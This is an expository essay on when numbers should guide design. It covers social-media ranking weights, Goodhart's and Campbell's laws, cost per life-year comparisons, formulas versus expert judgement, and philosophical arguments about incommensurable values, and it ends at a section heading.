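# When numbers should not guide design: the limits of metrics

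## What it means to let a number guide a design

A metric is a number, produced by a fixed procedure, that people treat as a sign of something they care about. Schools use test scores this way, hospitals use waiting times, social-media companies use clicks, and AI companies use people's ratings of their assistants' answers. Usually the metric is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for a value nobody measures directly, such as learning or health. Critics of design by numbers often say that not everything that counts can be counted, a slogan that combines several claims and is hard to judge until they are separated. A social-media feed is a convenient first example because a formula determines most of what it shows and the arithmetic is short.

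### Ranking two posts

Suppose someone opens an app and the software has two posts to show, A and B. One of them has to go on top. Most large platforms settle the matter by predicting what this person will do with each post. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describe the core of the usual ranking function (the formula that scores items) as a weighted sum. The software estimates the chance of each action, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. With only two actions the formula is:

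score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

The chances come largely from past behaviour. Drawing on his time as a data scientist at social platforms, Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by engagement* that the best predictors are often how much this user has engaged with similar posts and how much other users have engaged with this post.

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1, the ranking depends on the weight given to a comment.

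| Weight of a comment | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | tie |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | B |

The posts and the reader are the same in every row. Over a thousand viewers, A would bring about 100 likes and 10 comments, and B about 40 likes and 30 comments. Putting B first therefore loses three likes for each comment gained (60 likes for 20 comments), so the order flips at a weight of 3. Whoever sets the weights is judging how much quick approval is worth giving up for a bit more conversation. The formula counts a congratulatory comment and an insult the same unless engineers add a term that separates them.

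Such a formula adds up what people in the industry call engagement. Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, which includes clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent reading or watching. Retention describes users rather than items. It measures whether people keep choosing to use the platform, for example by counting how many are active each day or month. Engagement can be high without retention, since someone may click on many items one evening and never come back.

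Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes weights such as the 5 as reflecting people's views of how strongly each action signals value, which makes them judgements. A company might prefer to use data to find the weights that keep most users coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use give more precise estimates, but hidden differences between users bias them. The full formula often has hundreds of further terms. Even a perfect estimate would identify only the weights that produce the most retention, and would not show whether retention is the right goal.

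Weights can also differ by subject. In 2021 Facebook removed the weight that had raised political posts in the feed when its models predicted comments or shares. The company could still count comments on those posts, but predicted comments no longer raised their ranking.

### Five things to do with a number

Talk of being "data-driven" tends to blur the differences between at least five things a company can do with a number, such as the count of comments on a post. It can measure comments, which means only logging them. It can show the count under the post, where the author and every later reader will see it. It can decide with the count, as when an editor looks at it before choosing what to feature. It can reward the count, by paying authors per comment or by giving a bonus to the team whose new button produced more of them. Or it can maximise the count, by having software search thousands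 of posts for the one that scores highest.

Each of these can happen without the ones that come after it. A doctor measures a patient's temperature, tells the patient, and bases treatment partly on the reading, but nobody pays the patient for a low one. Deciding and maximising are also more different than they look. The editor may see that a dull story about the water supply drew four comments and still put it at the top. A pure ranking function can't make that exception, so it accounts for the importance of the water supply only if someone has already built that into the score.

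In machine learning, the measure is by definition the target from the start. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes training a neural network as adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function, a number that grows with the network's errors. A school can publish test scores without basing teachers' pay on them, but engineers who train a network this way need a quantity to optimize. They still choose which quantity to use, how hard to optimize it, and what the finished system gets to decide.

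### Three claims inside one slogan

Someone who objects to a metric may mean that designers cannot measure the thing in question, should not measure it, or should not optimise it (choose the option that scores highest).

Claims that something cannot be measured are often weaker than they sound. Thomas and Uminsky write that many things people care about cannot be measured, and they describe a 2017 study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed only which people had gone to a doctor, been tested and had the billing code for a stroke put in their file, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. A stroke is a physical event that doctors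 can detect, so the problem was with the available data, and better data would help. The study offers no evidence on whether dignity or friendship resists measurement in some deeper way.

Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist of *The New York Times*, made a practical version of the same claim in a 2018 essay for the Columbia Data Science Institute. He argued that a company cannot foresee everything its users will experience, and so cannot know in advance which metrics would capture it. He concluded that monitoring has to include interviews and other ways of hearing from users. This limit on foresight can shrink once the interviews turn up something worth counting.

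The moral claim is different because it applies even if measurement would work. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote on how to evaluate social programmes, urged his colleagues to test policies but refuse to use their methods to score individuals, such as students and welfare recipients. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that he also had a practical concern that people whose careers depend on an evaluation can sabotage it.

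Someone can object to optimising a number and still measure it often. A feed team that holds this view could track comments every hour, discuss them every week, and still give them no weight in the ranking. A more accurate instrument would address the objection that something can't be measured, but not the moral objection. It might even worsen the problems with optimising if it led people to optimise the number more aggressively.

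### Where the sayings come from

The saying that not everything that can be counted counts, and that some things that count can't be counted, is usually attributed to Einstein. Quote Investigator's *Not Everything That Can Be Counted Counts* (2010) traces it to the sociologist William Bruce Cameron, whose textbook *Informal Sociology* (1963) has both halves on page 13. The earliest link to Einstein that the site found is in a 1986 business book, published 31 years after his death, which gave no source. Cameron had published the first half alone in 1957, in a discussion of choosing a sensible unit. He observed that a hundred evening students taking one two-hour course each are not equivalent to a hundred day students taking sixteen hours each, so a bare headcount misleads. The first half applies well to clicks, which are easy to count and may not matter much, but neither half addresses what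 happens to a number after someone attaches a reward to it.

That idea came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money. Each country picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. Charles Goodhart wrote in his entry *Goodhart's law* for *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (2015) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, remarked that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia dates the conference to July 1975 and lists two papers by Goodhart in its proceedings.

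Goodhart later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He offered two reasons why it might hold. People change their behaviour when the rules change, a point economists know as the Lucas critique, and authorities that have announced a target have a motive to make it look as though they hit it. The original law is about a relationship between two quantities. The banks could still count money after 1975, but they could no longer infer much about inflation from the count.

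Campbell reached a similar view at about the same time by looking at schools and police forces. His "pessimistic laws" were that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and that the indicator will then distort the process it was supposed to monitor. To illustrate the pressure, he noted that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. He reasoned that votes had long carried jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. His example of distortion was police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it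 as mostly anecdotal.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the wording that most people now know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *Audit in the British University system* (Strathern, 1997), where she used the upper-second degree as her example, because the more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accountability who had written on the law the year before. Her version is shorter and broader than Goodhart's, and it places the failure in the measure itself rather than in a statistical relationship. It also states a tendency as a certainty. How far and how fast a measure decays depends on how loosely it was tied to the value it stood for and how hard people pursue the target.

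### Four levels at which a platform maximises something

"Facebook maximises engagement" can be true and false at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a metric can serve as an objective.

The company goal, such as revenue or the number of people active each day, is at the top. Below it are team goals, which typically run for six to twelve months. A company checks these by comparing users who received the team's new features with a holdout, a group of users who did not. The next level down is the launch test, an experiment of a week or two that helps the company decide whether to ship a single feature, often based on its effect on clicks. The ranking function is at the bottom, and it scores each item by the estimated chance that a particular user will click on it.

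Cunningham says that engagement dominates at the lower levels but not at the top. In his account, leadership cares most about long-run retention and would generally sacrifice a good deal of engagement to get it, but individual teams often receive short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. This is an insider's testimony, but he supports it by pointing out that most listed platforms publicly report their number of active users every quarter, while he knows of none that reports total engagement.

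The levels can lead to opposite decisions about the same change. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. A two-week launch test based on watch time might well have led YouTube to reject a change that the longer comparison supported.

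The problem of proxies also affects the top level. Wiggins quotes a leaked 2016 memo in which Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, called anything that connects more people more often "de facto good". On that view, the metric no longer stands in for profit or a principle, so there is nothing left to check it against.

There are four competing positions on what a designer should do about this. The first is to measure more and better, because a value without a number tends to get left out of the decision. The second is that some values have no common scale, so there is no correct rate for trading one against another. The third is that people who use metrics gradually come to want a high score instead of what they wanted before. The fourth is to measure freely but not to base pay, rank or an algorithm's objective on the number.

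## The case for putting numbers on what we value

People who want more and better measurement usually accept that metrics can mislead. But they think deciding without numbers is worse, because it still favours some goods over others, in ways outsiders cannot check. Their evidence comes mostly from public policy, where economists have put a monetary value on saving lives, and from psychology, where researchers have compared formulas with expert judgment.

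### What people gain by counting

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who teaches public policy at the University of Chicago, calls quantification essential in an essay for Boston Review, though he spends most of it on the dangers of numbers, including the charge that they flatten moral standards. He argues that quantifying requires people to define questions and concepts clearly, lets them compare policies seriously, and makes them face the trade-offs between those policies. It also replaces speculation and sentiment with something more precise and gives opponents something definite to contest.

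Measuring a goal forces a team to define it. A team working on a social feed can agree for years that it wants more good conversation. Once it tries to count good conversation, someone has to decide whether an insult qualifies, and whether ten replies between two people count as much as one reply each from ten people. The team's members probably disagreed about these questions all along without noticing.

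Bueno de Mesquita uses "contestability" to mean that once costs, benefits and values are expressed as numbers, everyone can see the terms of the debate and what would count as evidence. He considers this critical for democratic accountability. A citizen can dispute a calculation that values a year of life at $50,000, but can hardly dispute a minister's assurance that she weighed everything carefully.

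Counting can also bring out an argument that people would otherwise dismiss. In an earlier version of the essay, *The Aims of Public Policy Address* (2013), Bueno de Mesquita discusses a memo from the early 1990s in which Larry Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, defended moving polluting industry to low-wage countries. Bueno de Mesquita finds the memo's reasoning ruthless, but he thinks that comparing costs and benefits shows there is a serious argument for the policy, which a reader has to answer.

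### The hidden-weight argument

The main argument for putting explicit numbers on goods starts from scarcity. A health service has one budget and a feed has one top slot, so more of one good means less of another, and each choice implies a limit on how much of one the chooser would give up for the other. Suppose a government turns down a crash barrier that would cost $1 million and save ten years of life. It has acted as though a year of life were worth less than $100,000. If it then pays $5 million for a factory filter that saves a single year, it has acted as though a year were worth at least $5 million.

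No single value for a year of life is consistent with both decisions. If the government moved the $5 million from the filter to five such barriers, it would lose one year of life and gain fifty. An official who refuses on principle to put a price on life has still made both trades, and the refusal only makes it harder for anyone to notice that they conflict.

The same reasoning applies to the two posts described earlier, where putting B first meant giving up 60 likes for 20 comments. An editor who puts B first acts as though a comment were worth at least three likes, even if they have never assigned a weight to anything. Defenders of quantification conclude that designers inevitably use weights and can only choose whether to write them down.

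Some organisations put numbers on what they value. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that it costs about $7,000 to prevent the death of one child under five by distributing malaria nets. To compare this with the different benefits other charities produce, GiveWell uses explicit "moral weights", which set how much each outcome counts relative to the others. A donor who disagrees with the recommendation can point to the weight that seems wrong.

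The argument is weakest where it infers a rate from a choice. The government might have bought the filter because it thought the factory's neighbours had a right not to be poisoned, without having any view about the price of a year of life. A defender of the argument would treat that right as one more good to put into the calculation. An inconsistent budget doesn't settle whether the right belongs there, because that depends on the nature of values.

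### The cost of a year of life

The best-known attempt to expose such hidden prices is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues. They collected published economic analyses of measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States, from vaccinations to benzene controls, and converted the estimates to net cost per year of life saved.

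Among the 587 measures, some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for toxin control, almost 150 times the medical figure.

Tengs described the practical implications in a later report for NCPA, an American think tank. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. She calculated that moving $45,000 from the plants to screening would add 192 years of life among the children. The same sum saved about three days of life when spent at the plants. For 185 measures with national data, she estimated that the country was spending $21.4 billion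 a year to save 592,000 years of life, and that the same money could save 1,230,000 if spent on the most cost-effective measures.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, disputes much of this. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she argues that many of the expensive measures existed only in analysts' reports. No agency had even proposed the most expensive measure in the 1995 study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. In the follow-up study of 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed no implementation for just 20 of the 185. They must therefore have treated at least 59 environmental rules that never took effect as though someone were paying for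 them, when there was no such spending to move to other measures.

This affects the hidden-weight argument as well as the total. A government that rejects a measure costing $99 billion per year of life saved has shown no inconsistency, and may well have calculated the cost before deciding. Some of the spread also reflects disagreement among analysts. Heinzerling found the same ban on foam insulation listed twice, once at $11,000 per year of life saved and once at $220,000.

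She also shows that a cost per life-year itself depends on how benefits are weighted. Tengs and her colleagues acknowledged that their calculation gave no weight to nonfatal illnesses or damage to ecosystems. It also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted for about an eighth of a year now. Both choices make toxin control look worse, since its main measurable benefit is preventing cancer, which tends to appear late in life and long after exposure. The gap between $19,000 and $2.8 million is therefore poor evidence of how irrational American policy was.

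A comparison within medicine is more reliable, because both programmes existed and neither depends on guesses about cancer decades ahead. By Tengs's figures, the country was paying $158,000 per year of life for heart transplants while a fifth of black newborns went without the $236 screening. There may have been good reasons to fund transplants first, but the figures make it reasonable to ask what they were.

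Heinzerling's own critique shows how published numbers can be contested. She could find the twenty-fold disagreement over insulation because the study printed its ratios and references. But it did not list the measures counted as implemented, and she reports that the authors did not answer her requests for the list. Without it, she could not work out how much of the projected gain was real.

### Formulas against experts

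Psychologists have also asked whether people forecast better when they let a formula combine the information. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared trained judges with statistical formulas and concluded that the formulas were better at predicting outcomes such as success in graduate school.

Four decades later the evidence had grown to 136 studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, described the formula as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the human method. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of predictions about health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially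 better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, neither had much of an advantage, but there is still a case for the formula because it is usually cheaper and can be inspected.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how crude a formula could be and still beat human judgment. A linear model is a weighted sum, like the ranking function for the two posts. It is "proper" if its weights are fitted to past data and "improper" if they are guessed or all equal.

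Dawes's main example was 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The faculty rated them in 1969, after they had spent some years in the department, and Dawes compared three ways of predicting those ratings at the time of admission. He measured success by correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line.

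| Method of prediction | Correlation with later faculty rating |
|---|---|
| Average rating by the admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Test score, college grades and selectivity of college, with fitted weights | 0.38 |
| The same three items, with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the students because its rating scale had changed from year to year, so the exact gap is unreliable. Even the best method left most of the variation unexplained. But the direction of the result agrees with the larger body of studies. Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because they pick up chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes said fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases.

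Experts are still necessary in this account, because someone has to know which information to collect and whether more of it is a good or a bad sign. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors knew what to look for but combined it poorly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

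The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further than most, arguing that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and follow a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out.

### Why consistency alone helps

Surprisingly, a model of a person's judgments tends to predict more accurately than the person does. Researchers ask someone to make many predictions, fit a linear model to those predictions, and then use the model in the person's place. They don't use the true outcomes to fit the model, so it reflects only how the person usually weighs the information.

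In a study at the University of Illinois, psychology students predicted the first-year grades of other students, and a model of each judge's predictions was more accurate than the judge. Lewis Goldberg found the same for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% correctly and their models 72%, but that result reversed when Goldberg rescaled the financial data.

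The usual explanation is that a judgement has two parts, a settled policy and a wobble. The policy is how the person generally weighs grades against test scores. The wobble comes from things like fatigue, or an unusually strong applicant earlier in the pile. If the wobble has no connection with the outcome or the policy, it can only lower accuracy, and the loss is easy to calculate:

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of the policy × √(share of the variation in judgements that comes from the policy)

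Accuracy here means correlation with the outcome. Suppose the judge's policy, applied consistently, would correlate 0.40 with students' later success, but half the variance in the judge's actual judgements is random inconsistency. The judge's correlation is then 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28. The model applies the same policy without the inconsistency, so its correlation is 0.40, even though no one has learned anything new about the students.

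The gain comes without any improvement in the policy itself. If a committee habitually underrates applicants from little-known colleges, a model of that committee will underrate all of them. A defender of formulas would say that a consistent error is easier to find and correct than an intermittent one.

### Hubbard's answer to "you can't measure that"

These studies all used things that someone had already recorded. In *How to Measure Anything*, first published in 2007, the management consultant Douglas Hubbard addresses cases where people think there is nothing to record. He defines a measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, expressed as a quantity and based on observation, so it doesn't have to be exact. If a manager thinks that between 5% and 60% of customers are unhappy, and a few phone calls narrow that range to between 20% and 45%, she has made a measurement.

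From that definition, he argues that anything that matters can be measured. If a thing matters, having more of it must make some difference that people can observe. If they can observe that difference, they can observe it in some amount, even if only as more or less. Observing that amount narrows the range of what might be true.

Small samples help more than people expect. Suppose a team knows nothing about how long its users talked with close friends last week, and asks five of them at random. Each has an even chance of being above the median for all users. The chance that all five are above it is 1 in 32, and so is the chance that all five are below it. That leaves a 93.75% chance that the median lies between the lowest and highest answers. If the answers run from 10 minutes to 200, the team has a wide range for the median, where before it had none.

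Hubbard thinks a measurement is worth paying for only when it could change a decision and being wrong would be expensive. This makes his position more modest than his title, and it makes the bare claim that friendship or dignity "can't be measured" hard to defend. The interviews that Chris Wiggins wanted alongside a company's dashboards would count as measurement under Hubbard's definition whenever they narrowed an estimate.

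Such a broad definition supports fewer conclusions. An observable trace can have several causes. The medical records that seemed to predict strokes, for example, mostly showed who visited doctors. Minutes of conversation are a trace of friendship, but so are quarrels and long comfortable silences. Hubbard's argument shows that a designer can learn something about friendship by observing it, but it gives no reason to think that maximising any one trace of friendship is safe, or that friendship and privacy can be measured on the same scale.

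### When people react and disagree about the goal

The studies that compared formulas with experts had two advantages that designers often lack. First, everyone accepted the outcome used to score both sides, at least for the purpose of the test. Second, the people being judged could not respond to the formula. The Oregon students had applied between 1964 and 1967, before Dawes built any model of their success. If the department had announced that it would add up test scores, grades and college selectivity, some applicants would have crammed for the test and chosen easier courses, making those numbers a weaker measure of ability.

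Dawes also tried to predict marital happiness with a simple formula, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In one set of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, as did only 2 of the 30 happy ones. The formula's correlation with reported happiness was 0.40 in an Oregon study and 0.81 in a Texas one.

Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was higher because the couples there rated their happiness after they had kept count. One participant decided to divorce when she realised how much more she fought than loved. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises researchers to ask about the relationship first and count afterwards. The Texas couples had no reward at stake and no rival to beat. When there is a reward, people's reaction to being measured can do more harm. Bueno de Mesquita gives the example of doctors who are rewarded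 for good outcomes and respond by turning away the sickest patients.

A feed usually has neither advantage. The company may want retention, a user may want to feel informed, and a city may want its residents to argue less bitterly, and there is no neutral test for which of these the formula should predict. People who write posts can also see which ones do well and write more like them. It can even be unclear whether a signal is good or bad. Equal weights worked in Oregon because better grades were almost always a good sign, but more comments on a post may mean that readers enjoyed it or that it started a fight.

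Defenders reply that these are reasons to measure better. If a cost per life-year leaves out chronic illness, analysts can add it. If users and the company want different things, the team can ask users what they want and record the answers. If writers adapt to the formula, engineers can refit it. Defenders can also point out that people adapt to human judges. Dawes joked that letters of recommendation, which admissions committees read, measure an applicant's "ability to snow one's colleagues." The fair comparison for a flawed formula is with the people who would otherwise decide, who are also flawed, and in most of the studies they did no better than the formula.

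Dawes even had an answer for cases with no measurable outcome. Admissions committees would like to predict a student's professional fulfilment over a career, which nobody can define precisely or observe until twenty years later. He suggested that they could still list the qualities that probably lead to it and add up the scores. This is sensible advice, and it would make decisions more consistent. But without an outcome to check against, nobody can show that the formula predicts better than the committee, so the 136 studies support his advice only by analogy.

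Better measurement does fix some problems with metrics, and how many it can fix is partly an empirical question. The appeal to better measurement is less convincing when the problem is choosing a goal. With good enough experiments, a feed team could learn how many extra quarrels it causes for every thousand extra conversations. The team would still have to decide how many quarrels a thousand conversations are worth, and the hidden-weight argument assumes that some rate is the right one.

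## The case that some values have no common scale

Many philosophers deny that there is a right rate of exchange between goods as different as music and money, or liberty and safety. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern debate to a 1958 lecture in which Isaiah Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash because they have no common measure. If he was right, better measurement would not settle such conflicts, because there would be no common quantity to measure.

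### No shared unit, or no ranking at all

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The followers of Pythagoras believed that whole numbers and their ratios could describe everything, but then discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Yet the diagonal is longer, so two things can lack a common unit and still have a definite order.

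Values are incommensurable when they share no unit of measurement. Options are incomparable when no ranking of them is true, not even a rough one. Someone may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without knowing how much better, and so can rank the two without a unit. A weighted sum needs units, but an editor deciding which of two stories to put on top needs only a ranking.

Writers use the terms "incommensurability" and "incomparability" differently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes incommensurability as covering "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, applies the term to any two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. In this report, "hard case" means such a pair.

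Things can also be compared only in some particular respect. A career in law may clearly be better than one in music for financial security, but that leaves open which would be the better life.

### The small pay rise

The best-known argument that hard cases exist uses a choice of careers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose she has thought it over and neither career seems better. Then the law firm adds $500 a year to its offer. The argument has three premises:

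1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. Law with the extra $500 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $500 is still not better than music.

If the careers in law and music had been exactly equal, an extra $500 for law would have made it the better choice. It doesn't, so they were not equal. By contrast, when two posts tie in a ranking formula, a slightly higher chance of a like for one of them breaks the tie.

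This matters for measurement because two numbers on one scale are either equal or one is larger. If a single number gave the overall worth of each career, then law would be better, music would be better, or they would be equal. If the argument succeeds, none of these is true, and no pair of numbers can represent the two careers correctly. The third premise is the most doubtful, because it depends on the person's sense that $500 changes nothing, and she might be wrong.

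### Ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

The simplest explanation of the result is that one career really is better and she does not know which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, responds with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student would still have found the choice hard if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. This addresses ignorance of the facts, but he might also not have known how much each fact mattered. It is hard to see what he could observe to find out, so a designer can do little with this explanation even if it is true.

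John Broome, a moral philosopher, argues in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume that hard cases are a form of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs exactly would not settle whether they are bald. He thinks "better" works the same way. On the theory he uses, a vague word has many exact meanings, each with a slightly different cutoff, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of those meanings.

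For the two careers, each exact meaning of "better" could be an exact weight on fulfilment relative to pay. Suppose law scores 8 for pay and 4 for fulfilment, music scores 3 for pay and 8 for fulfilment, and any weight from 1 to 2 is a reasonable interpretation of "better".

| Weight on fulfilment | Law | Law with a small rise (0.2) | Law with a large rise (4) | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.2 | 16 | 11 |
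| 1.5 | 14 | 14.2 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.2 | 20 | 19 |

Law is ahead at a weight of 1 and music is ahead at the other two, so neither is definitely better. As in Raz's example, the small rise doesn't change which is ahead at any weight. The large rise puts law ahead at every weight, which makes it definitely better.

Broome once gave a general argument that vagueness about which option is better leaves no room for incomparability. It relied on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is unclear whether Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. When he chooses a holiday destination, he cares only about whether the country is large. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that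 France is definitely better, and so definitely large, which contradicts its being a borderline case. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Elson favours the vagueness view and defends it without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Broome now puts more weight on a puzzle about repeated choices. On Monday Sartre's student can stay at home or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. On Tuesday only a dangerous route is left, and he takes it. If the options in each choice were definitely neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal, then neither choice was wrong, yet he has ended up with the dangerous route when he could have had the safe one. On the vagueness view, he did make a mistake, because at any exact weighting either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous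 route. He chose staying over the safe route and then the dangerous route over staying, so at least one choice was wrong, even if there is no definite answer as to which.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, proposes that the two careers are "on a par". *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes parity as a fourth relation that does not reduce to better, worse or equal. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step along the series cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo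 too.

Critics reject her claim about small steps. Small steps also make vague words hard to handle, since losing a single hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. In answer to the puzzle of the student, she thinks that someone who faces a hard choice can commit to one side and so give himself a new reason to stick to it. Broome replies that people can also drift into a decision without committing to anything.

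Raz took the more radical view that the careers are incomparable. Whichever of these philosophers is right, there is no single correct weight for data to reveal, unless the difficulty is only ignorance. Their views still allow some weights to be wrong. In the table, a weight of 20 on fulfilment would make the large pay rise irrelevant, and someone who thinks the reasonable range stops at 2 can call that weight a mistake.

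### Goods that a price would damage

Raz also made a stronger claim, that putting certain goods on a scale is wrong even if the resulting number is accurate. Suppose someone offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month. He will probably be insulted, and Raz thinks the insult depends on what marriage means. Part of being a spouse or a friend is believing that companionship and money should not be exchanged for each other, so someone who starts working out a fair price is no longer a friend in the full sense.

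Raz thought that someone who chose money over companionship had chosen another kind of life, which might be good in many ways but could not include this kind of companionship. He did not consider the choice irrational, as he would have if he thought companionship was worth more than money.

Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may matter little for design, since designers work within conventions. The harder problem is that couples do spend months apart for well-paid jobs, and few people call it a betrayal. The offence therefore seems to lie in explicitly offering money for time apart, so Raz's argument applies best to products that make such an exchange explicit. A company could perhaps estimate quite accurately how much money each user would accept to drop a friend, but the argument gives it a reason not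 to calculate the figure, and especially not to show it to anyone.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that different goods call for different kinds of valuing. On her account, to call something good is roughly to say that it makes sense to value it. She holds that a comparison of two goods' overall worth is neither true nor false if it would serve no practical purpose.

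She gives three kinds of example. Ranking every work of art by its beauty would be foolish and boring. A free Sunday afternoon should leave room for whims. And a person who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would normally ask what she owes her mother and her friend, without working out which is worth more.

Chang answers each. People sometimes do have to compare such goods, as a museum must when it can afford only one painting. Few choices are best left to whim. And two goods can be comparable without sharing any property. Her first answer is the most damaging to Anderson, because it means that a comparison can have a point as soon as a budget runs short. But it justifies only the comparison the museum needs to make, not scoring the whole collection.

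### The Orme Dam

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric. They treat it as something people do to goods, often with political consequences, since whoever chooses the metric gains power over what counts in a decision.

Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes the federal Bureau of Reclamation's plan to build the Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, near Phoenix, Arizona. The reservoir would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a community of Yavapai. In 1976 the residents voted against selling the land. They regarded it as part of who they were as a people, so no sum could be a fair price.

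Some analysts in the agency wanted the dam's social effects to count, so they tried to include the Yavapai's losses in a formal comparison of the alternatives. Espeland argues that this brought the community's concerns into the decision but also distorted them, because it treated the land as one interest to weigh against others, which the Yavapai denied it was. The government gave up the dam in 1981.

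A bigger number would not have answered the Yavapai's objection, since they were not complaining that the agency had offered too little. An economist could reply, perhaps rightly, that the analysts were doing the Yavapai a service by putting a number on the loss, because a loss with no entry in the study is likely to count as zero.

### Kelman and the economists

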